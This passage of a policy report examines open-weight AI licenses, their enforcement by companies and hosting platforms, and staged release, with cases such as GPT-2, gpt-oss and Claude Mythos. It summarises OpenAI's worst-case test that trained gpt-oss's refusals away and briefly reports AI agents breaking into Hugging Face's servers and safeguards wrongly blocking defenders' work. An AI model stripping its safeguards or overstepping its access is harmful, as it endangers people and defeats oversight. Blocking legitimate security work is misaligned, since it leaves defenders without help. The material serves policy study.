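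Agency approval could have improved the wording of licenses, for instance by replacing vague bans with specific ones, but it would not have given developers a copyright in their weights or a contract with people who never clicked to accept the license. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) instead proposes that lawmakers void some of the terms AI companies impose and penalize companies that keep using unenforceable ones. Such a penalty would make developers more cautious about copying a long list of prohibitions into their licenses, though it might also deter them from including a sensible safety clause that no court has yet tested.

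## How companies and hosting platforms respond to the terms

A company that sells products under its own name usually has good reasons to follow a model's license, even if its lawyers doubt that a court would enforce it. Hosting platforms can take a model down under their own rules, without proving that anyone broke a license.

### Why companies follow uncertain terms

In its 2026 guide, Cooley calls the license the first legal issue for many companies, ahead of copyright and regulation. It advises them to confirm before using a model that the license permits their plans, including fine-tuning and redistribution. The answer can change as a product develops, because a model may carry fewer obligations when a company's staff use it internally than when it is part of a product the company sells. Cooley also recommends checking the license history of any weights that someone else has modified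 or passed on. This could reveal restrictions that an earlier uploader left out.

Customers also give companies a reason to follow the terms. Contracts for business software often include a warranty that the seller has the right to use everything in the product. Suppose a company sells hospitals scheduling software built on a model with a non-commercial clause. A hospital could complain that the company broke the warranty, even if the model's developer never sued. The company could reply that copyright doesn't protect weights and that it never needed permission, but it would rather avoid that dispute with a customer.

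The license comes up again if the owners sell the company. The buyer's lawyers will ask which outside components the product contains and what terms cover them. If they find a model that the company may have no right to use, the buyer can offer less or insist that the company replace the model before the sale.

Even a small risk of a legal dispute can lead a company to avoid a model if a good alternative exists. In a hypothetical case, replacing a model after launch would cost $2 million, and the company's lawyers see a 5% chance of having to do so. The expected cost is 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000. If an equally good model under Apache 2.0 would take $30,000 of extra engineering, the company should choose that one. If no other model is nearly as good, the company may accept the risk or pay for a commercial license.

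Companies that run a model themselves also have less protection than customers of a hosted service. Cooley points out that they may have no indemnity (a provider's promise to cover certain losses) if the model's output infringes someone's rights or is discriminatory. A cautious lawyer won't want to add a license dispute to those risks.

Finally, a company that builds on a model will probably want the next version. The developer doesn't need a court order to refuse a deal with a company that ignored its terms. Cooley advises companies to plan for changes in a model's license or availability.

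All of this is lawyers' advice to companies, and law firms earn money from license reviews. Two cases show what happened when large companies did not name the model they had built on.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. The announcement didn't mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

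Moonshot's license allowed Cursor to build on the model, but it has a condition for large companies, which Willison quotes in full. If a commercial product has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month, the company must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in the product's user interface. The condition also covers derivatives, so it still applies if a company trains the model further. The blog WhyOps put Cursor's revenue at eight times the threshold.

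Accounts differ on who identified Composer 2's base model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. WhyOps suggests that the clue was a text string pointing to a fine-tuned Kimi model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined Composer 2. Users and Kimi employees may both have contributed.

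Cursor confirmed the connection on March 20. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, wrote that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. He also wrote that Cursor was following the license. The Decoder reports that Cursor's commercial license ran through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it "was a miss" to leave Kimi out of the blog post, according to Dataconomy.

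Moonshot sided with Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). The company congratulated the Cursor team, said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation, and described Cursor's access through Fireworks as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

It is unclear whether Cursor broke the license. The public terms require the name in the product's interface, but Sanger's apology was for a blog post. Moonshot may have agreed on different terms with Fireworks that replaced the display requirement, but the companies didn't address this in their statements. Moonshot got its credit within days without any public legal threat. It had little reason to attack Cursor, since a well-known customer was good publicity for its model.

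Cursor's customers are programmers, who are better than most people at spotting such clues and more likely to care about credit. A company with less technical customers might have kept the secret for longer. Robinson also wrote that Cursor would do "full pretraining" in the future, meaning it would train a model from scratch. That would free the company from other developers' licenses but cost much more.

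### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3

The Japanese internet company Rakuten released the weights of Rakuten AI 3.0, a large Japanese-language model, without naming the model it came from. The model card lists the license as Apache 2.0 and credits only "the open-source community".

Anyone could download the files, so the origin was even easier to find than Composer 2's. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that developers found it in less than a day. The configuration file listed the model type as "deepseek_v3", and the number of layers (61) and other settings also matched DeepSeek V3. According to Coinlive, a Japanese government program had supported the project with computing power, so the public had some interest in knowing how much of the model was Rakuten's own work.

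KOCPC reports that Rakuten removed DeepSeek's MIT license and later added a notice file. Whether adding the file was enough to comply depends on which version of DeepSeek V3 Rakuten used. The original came with DeepSeek's own license, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0* classes as "source-available" rather than open source. That license requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its list of forbidden uses. DeepSeek released an improved V3 under the MIT license in March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025).

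If Rakuten started from the improved version, it only had to keep the copyright notice and license text, and could have fixed the omission by adding one short file. If it started from the original, it also dropped the list of forbidden uses by releasing the model under Apache 2.0. The model type doesn't show which version Rakuten used, because both have the same design. KOCPC assumes the MIT license applies.

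Cursor and Rakuten both responded to public embarrassment rather than a court order. But credit is easy to give, and neither company had to withdraw its model, so the cases are weaker evidence of what a company would do if following the license meant giving up a profitable product.

### User and revenue thresholds

Besides requiring credit, some licenses set a threshold, usually in users or revenue, above which a company needs the developer's permission.

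| License | Which companies it affects | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | More than 700 million monthly users | Request a license from Meta, which may refuse |
| Kimi K2.5 | More than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the model's name |
| Devstral 2, from Mistral | More than $20 million in monthly revenue | Get separate permission for any use |
| Kimi K3 | Sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over 12 months | Sign an agreement before commercial use |
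| Muse Spark Open | Take in more than $20 million over 12 months and want to sell access | Notify Meta and sign an agreement |

Llama's threshold of 700 million monthly users affects only a handful of companies, most of them Meta's rivals. It is based on a company's users in the month before Meta released a given version, so a startup that later grows past the threshold can keep using that version.

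Meta set a much lower threshold for Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Financial Express reports that the threshold is $20 million in revenue, including that of affiliated companies, and that the requirement applies to businesses that offer the model or its outputs through an API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Developers may use Muse Spark Open to train smaller models.

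Mistral's Devstral 2 license sets its revenue threshold at $20 million a month, while Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open set theirs at $20 million a year. Mistral's threshold is therefore twelve times as high and affects fewer companies, but its license restricts them more. According to Willison, it withholds all rights from anyone whose company or employer exceeds the limit. Read literally, it would bar a programmer at a large bank from even trying the model at home.

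Moonshot's license distinguishes selling access to K3 from selling a product that contains it. Under the definition quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, a company sells access if its customers can use or fine-tune the model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes services that only relay requests to another host and products that use the model only within specific features. A cloud company that lets customers send K3 any prompt would therefore need an agreement, but a travel site that uses K3 to summarize hotel reviews would not. A coding assistant like Cursor's would probably count as a product, but the case is less clear because its users type very varied requests.

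These conditions are much easier to police than a ban on harmful uses, because the developer doesn't need to know what anyone asked the model. Sellers advertise their service, and Meta's announcement lists seven platforms that offer Muse Spark Open. A private company's revenue can be harder to check, but most serious hosts will exceed Moonshot's and Meta's low limit.

A large host also has money and can't easily disappear, and the developer has a financial reason to pursue it. Meta had less to gain from pursuing the Chinese researchers who used a Llama model for military work. GZERO Media's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* reports that Meta told Reuters it had taken action, without specifying what, and called the alleged role of one outdated model "irrelevant".

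An agreement could also require the host to log requests and ban abusers, but we don't know whether Moonshot's or Meta's agreements do this.

The agreements also give governments something to regulate. Graham and Xu warn that Moonshot's search for revenue creates a new risk while the US government is debating how to block or discourage the use of Chinese models. If American hosts need a contract with Moonshot to sell access to K3, the government could stop them by forbidding the contract. Hosts need no such contract for a model under the MIT license, so the government would have to restrict the use of the model itself.

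### Removal by hosting platforms

In *Moderating model marketplaces* (2023), Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale study how three platforms remove models they host. They report that Hugging Face's first terms of service, from 2021, let the company take down anything at its sole discretion. Hugging Face wrote more detailed rules after removing GPT-4chan. By August 2023, these rules banned harassment, malware and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. They also banned content that violated "an applicable License".

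A hosting platform can often act on what an uploader has posted, without establishing who owns the weights or whether the uploader accepted a contract. If someone names a model after an actress and illustrates it with fake nudes, a moderator can see what it is for. Gorwa and Veale distinguish between acting on a model's intended use, misuse that has already happened, and misuse that seems likely. Intended use is the easiest to judge, because the title and description often reveal it. Proving actual misuse requires monitoring outside the site, and judging likely misuse requires a forecast.

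Moderators can deal with specialized deepfake models more easily than with the general image models they come from. Someone can use Stable Diffusion to make a fake nude, but people also use it for thousands of harmless purposes, so platforms are reluctant to remove it.

Platforms can also take milder steps, such as turning off the demonstration on a model's page, ranking the model lower in searches or requiring a login. GitHub seems to have put a face-swapping tool behind a login in 2018 and dropped the requirement the next year. Gorwa and Veale suggest that gates which don't verify users' details could be seen as "friction theatre", though a login may still deter casual misuse.

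A platform can make mistakes when it enforces a developer's license instead of its own rules. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users generate singing in the voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The uploader had built it with a voice-conversion tool whose license prohibited "religious and political activities", and Hugging Face's staff cited that clause. Hugging Face at first concealed who had asked for the removal, then said it was the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether officials had applied pressure.

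Many countries would treat a depiction of Xi singing as legitimate satire. In 2021, GitHub received similar requests from China, based on Chinese law rather than a license, and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide. Hugging Face enforced the tool's license, which turned a few sentences written by the tool's developers into a rule about political speech.

Gorwa and Veale argue more generally that licenses make poor moderation standards. Hugging Face lets developers use any license they like, so its staff may have to interpret thousands of different rules. Some rules are also vague. One RAIL prohibits realistic images of people unless the user discloses that they are synthetic, which leaves a moderator to decide whether a fake nude is realistic enough to break the rule. A victim could use this vagueness to get an abusive model removed, but a politician could use it against satire.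 A site-wide rule against sexual images of people who haven't consented is clearer, and it applies even to models under Apache 2.0.

### Civitai's rules and the copies that survive

Civitai, a site that hosts image models, opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Gorwa and Veale quote staff saying they had copied their terms from a standard hosting contract and that "none of us are lawyers". Users complained about models that generated sexual images, including some of girls who looked underage.

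In mid-2023 Civitai tightened its rules, banning suggestive depictions of real people and saying that images of them should meet a "conservative high school dress code". Software checked uploaded images for mature content, and human moderators reviewed new images from models labeled as depicting a real person or a minor. However, the label seems to have depended on the uploader, and someone making abusive images had a reason to leave it off. The news site 404 Media found uploaders who used coded names to hide their purpose.

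Civitai users prepared for models to be removed. One wrote of spending an hour downloading all the celebrity models they had liked, in case the site took them down. In April 2024 Civitai itself introduced Vault, a storage feature that let users who had saved a model keep using it after it was deleted from the site, including when a moderator had removed it.

Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Users moved many of the removed models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them that July. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale with DeepNude, an app that created fake nudes of women. After its creator withdrew it in 2019, other people posted copies on GitHub. GitHub removed those, but Gorwa and Veale found several copies there in the fall of 2023.

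Payment companies had more influence over Civitai than most regulators did. US law protects platforms from liability for most of what users post. In the European Union, a platform can become liable if it knows about specific illegal material and fails to remove it quickly. The EU's strictest platform rules apply only to sites with at least 45 million monthly users there, and even GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023. But a site that charges for membership can't operate for long if nobody will process its payments. Gorwa and Veale had suggested using payment pressure against sites that refuse to moderate, but noted that such sites might move to harder-to-reach parts of the internet.

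As with GPT-4chan, removing these models mainly made them harder to find.

### The cost of compliance and the move toward permissive licenses

Restrictive terms slow down the companies that follow them and sometimes keep those companies from using a better model. A company that wants to compare five models may have to pay lawyers to read five licenses, while one that ignores the terms can start work immediately. Large companies can afford the review, but licenses with revenue limits exclude them.

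Developers may lose users as a result. In April 2025 Willison wrote that Llama's license was becoming "much more of a liability" for Meta because rival models had caught up. He thought the license was just restrictive enough to turn some users toward other models. This is one observer's opinion, but it fits the calculation above, in which a good alternative makes even a small legal risk not worth taking.

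DeepSeek moved to a standard license with V3, and Google did the same with Gemma 4. Of the leading Chinese models that Willison listed in July 2025, only Kimi K2 had a custom license. Alibaba released its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and Z.ai, another Chinese company, released its models under the MIT license.

The largest models are a partial exception. Moonshot required only a display of the model's name for K2.5, but added the separate agreement for K3. Mistral released the 24-billion-weight version of Devstral 2 under Apache 2.0 and restricted the 123-billion-weight version. Meta used Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer and commercial terms for the much larger Muse Spark Open. Few people can run a model that big on their own machines, so more of its users will pay a host, and the developer can ask the host for a share.

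We can't tell how much companies' legal worries contributed to the change. DeepSeek neither announced nor explained its new license. Developers may have wanted more users or wanted to qualify for the European exemption for open-source models, which TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* connects to Meta's release strategy. To isolate the effect of legal worries, researchers could ask companies which models they rejected and why, or measure how adoption changed after a developer switched the license on an existing model.

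## How staged release compares with restrictive terms

Restrictive terms apply to people who already have the weights. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, by model size or user group, and looks for harm between steps. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2 and documented what it learned in unusual detail.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, which impressed people at the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was publishing only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce misleading news, spam and abuse in bulk. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped few would at first, which would give everyone else time to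 discuss the consequences.

In May the company adopted a plan to release larger versions one at a time.

| Released in 2019 | Weights | OpenAI's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Research with partners and others on misuse and benefits |
| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the previous version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

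The last release came on November 5, according to Synced (2019), 264 days after the announcement.

Meanwhile, four research organizations studied the unreleased model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes the agreement they signed. They could not pass the model on, could use it only for approved purposes, and had to report every four weeks.

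OpenAI reported in August that when researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing, 72% of one group judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The researchers later compared three sizes of the model on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

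A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and generated synthetic propaganda for all four ideologies. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether fine-tuning makes the model's text harder to detect.

OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. The company thought a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If a detector misjudges 5% of human writing, a website with a million human posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag 1,000.

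OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing spam and phishing, but most seemed to know little about machine learning. By November OpenAI had seen no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases of it, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### The replication by two students

In late August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the third version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling published their own 1.5-billion-weight model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from AI2 and the University of Washington, and reused a text encoder that OpenAI had published with its small versions. On most test sets, their model predicted text about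 as well as OpenAI's.

They argued that holding back a model works only if it is hard to reproduce, and that two beginners had just shown this one wasn't. They also thought large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed one. The training data they collected proved useful in its own right. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that it was still drawing close to 500,000 downloads a month four years later.

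By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five other groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released the full-sized model. Connor Leahy, who had trained his own version, explained in an *Addendum* that he was withholding it because he thought someone could save a good deal of computing power by starting from it, even though it was weaker than the original. OpenAI's example may have influenced several of these groups, but one exception was enough to make a full-sized model public, just as one person who breaks a promise not to share a checkpoint can make it public.

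A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the site fast.ai, set out the case for full release because that side had received little thoughtful attention. It took no final position on whether OpenAI had been wrong. In August, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had concluded that both the staging and the partnerships were worth repeating.

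The partner studies are the best argument for that verdict. They gave OpenAI measurements it did not have in February, and the company used one of them to justify the last release. It's harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse even in the ten weeks when the Brown model was already public, which suggests the full model was not very dangerous. By then other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI wrote that it was continuing the staged release partly to provide a complete test case.

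### Solaiman's gradient and the point of no return

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways of releasing an AI system in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Irene Solaiman had been the lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and by then worked at Hugging Face. The last column of the table adds what each level means for a developer who later reconsiders the release.

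| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | Yes |
| Staged | More over time | GPT-2 | Only the steps still to come |
| Hosted | A website or app | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Access for their own software | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | The weights, data and code | BLOOM | No |

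Developers can gate either a hosted model or a download by requiring approval for access, but gating is much less effective for downloads. Solaiman calls gates on downloadable systems "unreliable as a technical mechanism" but still considers them a useful barrier.

If a tester finds a serious problem while the weights are still only on the developer's servers, the developer can cancel the next stage of the release. Once a gated download has opened, the developer can only stop new downloads. GPT-2's staged release was only partly reversible, because OpenAI could have withheld the 1.5-billion-parameter version in November but could not have recalled the 774-million-parameter version it had released in August.

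The other difference is that staged release can help the developer learn things such as whether a model can help an amateur make a weapon, which neither a gate nor a license does. This works only if someone runs the tests and the developer is willing to act on a bad result.

### Testing gpt-oss before release

A developer who intends to publish weights can still hold them back for testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers usually report how often a new open model refuses harmful requests. That rate is little guide to the risk of open weights, because people can train the refusals away. The OpenAI team therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible.

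The team imitated an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

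For comparison, the team used o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a "High" rating means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

- On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on all the others.
- On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.
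- On hacking, it scored below o3, and neither model could break into a simulated network without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI ran the tests while it could still have decided against release.

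This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, though it has limits. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to publish. The team used fairly simple tools and small sets of training problems, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. The weights will also stay available, so attackers can apply methods that nobody had in 2025. On the other hand, the team did not give rival open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

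As a safeguard, OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's original training, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. A developer who relied on the filtering without testing it would have overestimated its effect.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In 2026, Anthropic staged access to a model whose weights it never released. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, was 27 years old. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 launch partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.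 These organizations were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) reports that the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project. By then, the first partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to the human work of verifying, reporting and patching each one.

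On June 9, 63 days after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When they detect such a request, a weaker model answers instead. Users see a message saying so, as DeepLearning.AI describes in *Behold Mythos!*, and Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help it deal with malicious activity. Approved organizations got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

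All these controls, and the ability to withdraw access, depend on Anthropic running the model itself. According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export-control directive after the release to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* links to a report that Anthropic had to take down access. A government could not have suspended access to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September 1 a successor, Fable 5.1, was available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals.

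Rivals can learn from a model's answers even when its weights are private. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Distillation means training on a stronger model's outputs. If the accusation is true, hosted access helped a competitor produce open weights sooner.

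### How much delay a restriction buys

A simple measure of delay is the time from a model's announcement until the public can get the same abilities without the developer's permission. That can happen in three ways, and the earliest one counts:

delay = the shortest of (time to a leak, time to a replication, time to an equally capable ungated release by someone else).

The developer's own unrestricted release also ends the delay, if nothing else has ended it first.

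LLaMA's gated release delayed misusers by 7 days, counting to the later of the two reported leak dates. Companies that obeyed the license waited weeks or months for a good alternative, while misusers could use the leaked weights. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI opened hosted access, by Solaiman's count. No leak of the full GPT-2 became public, but the Brown replication appeared after about six months. OpenAI held the model back for almost nine months, and the last two and a half added little because the replication was already available.

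This measures the delay for the general public. An organization with money and skilled staff could obtain a comparable model sooner, as the groups that had privately replicated GPT-2 by August did. The measure also doesn't account for the possibility that a replication may be slightly worse than the original. The restriction itself can shorten the delay by prompting others to replicate the model, as it did with the Brown team, which built its model because OpenAI had not released one.

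Today the third route is often the shortest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (December 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

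A three-month gap limits what a closed developer can achieve by delaying release. Suppose a company needs two months to test a new model and its customers need another three to fix the flaws it finds. If an open model catches up after three months, the company can finish its tests, but its customers will have had only one month for repairs. Holding the model back longer would cost the company sales, and people could still get the same ability from the open model.

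The limit is tighter for developers of open weights, because they have to compare their model with the best open one. Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by these figures. If Amazon had held Ergo back for another month, the public would still have had a model of its general ability. Such a delay could still be worthwhile if Ergo were unusually good at something dangerous, which an average over many tests can hide.

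For Mythos Preview, a gap of six to seven months from April 7 would end in October or early November 2026. This is a rough guide, because the estimate does not identify an open model that matches Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic similarly expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The first Glasswing partners therefore probably had at least half a year to make repairs before anyone could download a comparable model. The same amount of time was less useful in GPT-2's case, because nobody had a comparable list of repairs to make.

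### The five effects compared

The table compares staged release with the conditions from earlier sections. The staged release row covers the period before the weights are public. After that, the developer can rely only on any terms it attached.

| Condition | Prevention | Deterrence | Traceability | Sanction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Only of people refused, until an ungated copy appears | Slight | Names of those who used the gate, often unchecked | Can block further downloads | Often a day or less if the license allows copies |
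| Non-sharing pledge | Until one person breaks it | Good in a small group with something to lose | Only with marked copies | A legal claim against a leaker the developer can identify | From days to months, depending mostly on group size |
| Research-only clause | Little | Strong for companies, weak for private users | None | Possible against a visible business | Months for companies that obey, none for others |
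| Acceptable-use policy | Little | Some for companies, little for misusers | None | No known lawsuit, but hosts can cite it | None |
| Staged release | Strong for people outside the current stage | Good if the developer logs use | Good for partners and hosted users | Can close accounts and cancel later steps | Until a leak, a replication or an equal release |

Staged release does best in every column, but it often relies on the weaker tools. For example, OpenAI's partners held GPT-2's weights under a non-sharing pledge, and a leak by any of them would have ended the experiment. Anthropic avoided that risk by letting partners use Mythos Preview only through hosted services. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit of an early stage without sharing the weights, unless partners need them for their research.

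### Objections to staging

Staged release favors whoever the developer lets in first. Project Glasswing's launch partners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services also sell access to the model. They could repair their products months before smaller competitors could use the same tool. Anthropic had a reasonable basis for its choices, since it estimated that an attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. But a company that picks its own testers can pick friendly ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that testers may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets access. Anthropic has said that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing's.

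Under staged release, everyone else has to wait, including people with good reasons to want access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced security tools, but about 200 had Mythos Preview in June. GPT-2 had four named research partners, while the Brown students tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers about technical details and got no answer.

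Safeguards on the public version can also obstruct defenders. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI in its investigation. CBS News reports that safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

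Critics of GPT-2's release also suspected a publicity stunt. The Next Web reported that OpenAI briefed selected journalists in advance, which led to a wave of same-day stories about an AI too dangerous to release. It suggested "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator" as an accurate headline. Advance briefings are normal, and a developer can sincerely worry about a model while enjoying the attention. Still, announcing that a model is too dangerous to release advertises it, so outsiders need test results they can check.

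The hardest problem is deciding when to take the next step. OpenAI listed the factors it considered for GPT-2, such as ease of use, likely replication and demand for good uses, but gave no threshold for any of them. In August it said that Cornell's findings made it more cautious about releasing models, and in November it cited Cornell's later findings as a reason to go ahead. Both statements are defensible, but nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted the decision from Cornell's numbers. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after writing, on June 2, 2026, that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed the highly robust safeguards that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need.

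For gpt-oss, OpenAI both set the threshold, a "High" level of risk, and judged whether the model had reached it. It also asked how much the model would add to what other open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that question alone. If each developer releases a model only slightly more capable than the last, each release looks like a small step, but together they can bring open models to a level of capability that everyone would have refused at the start.
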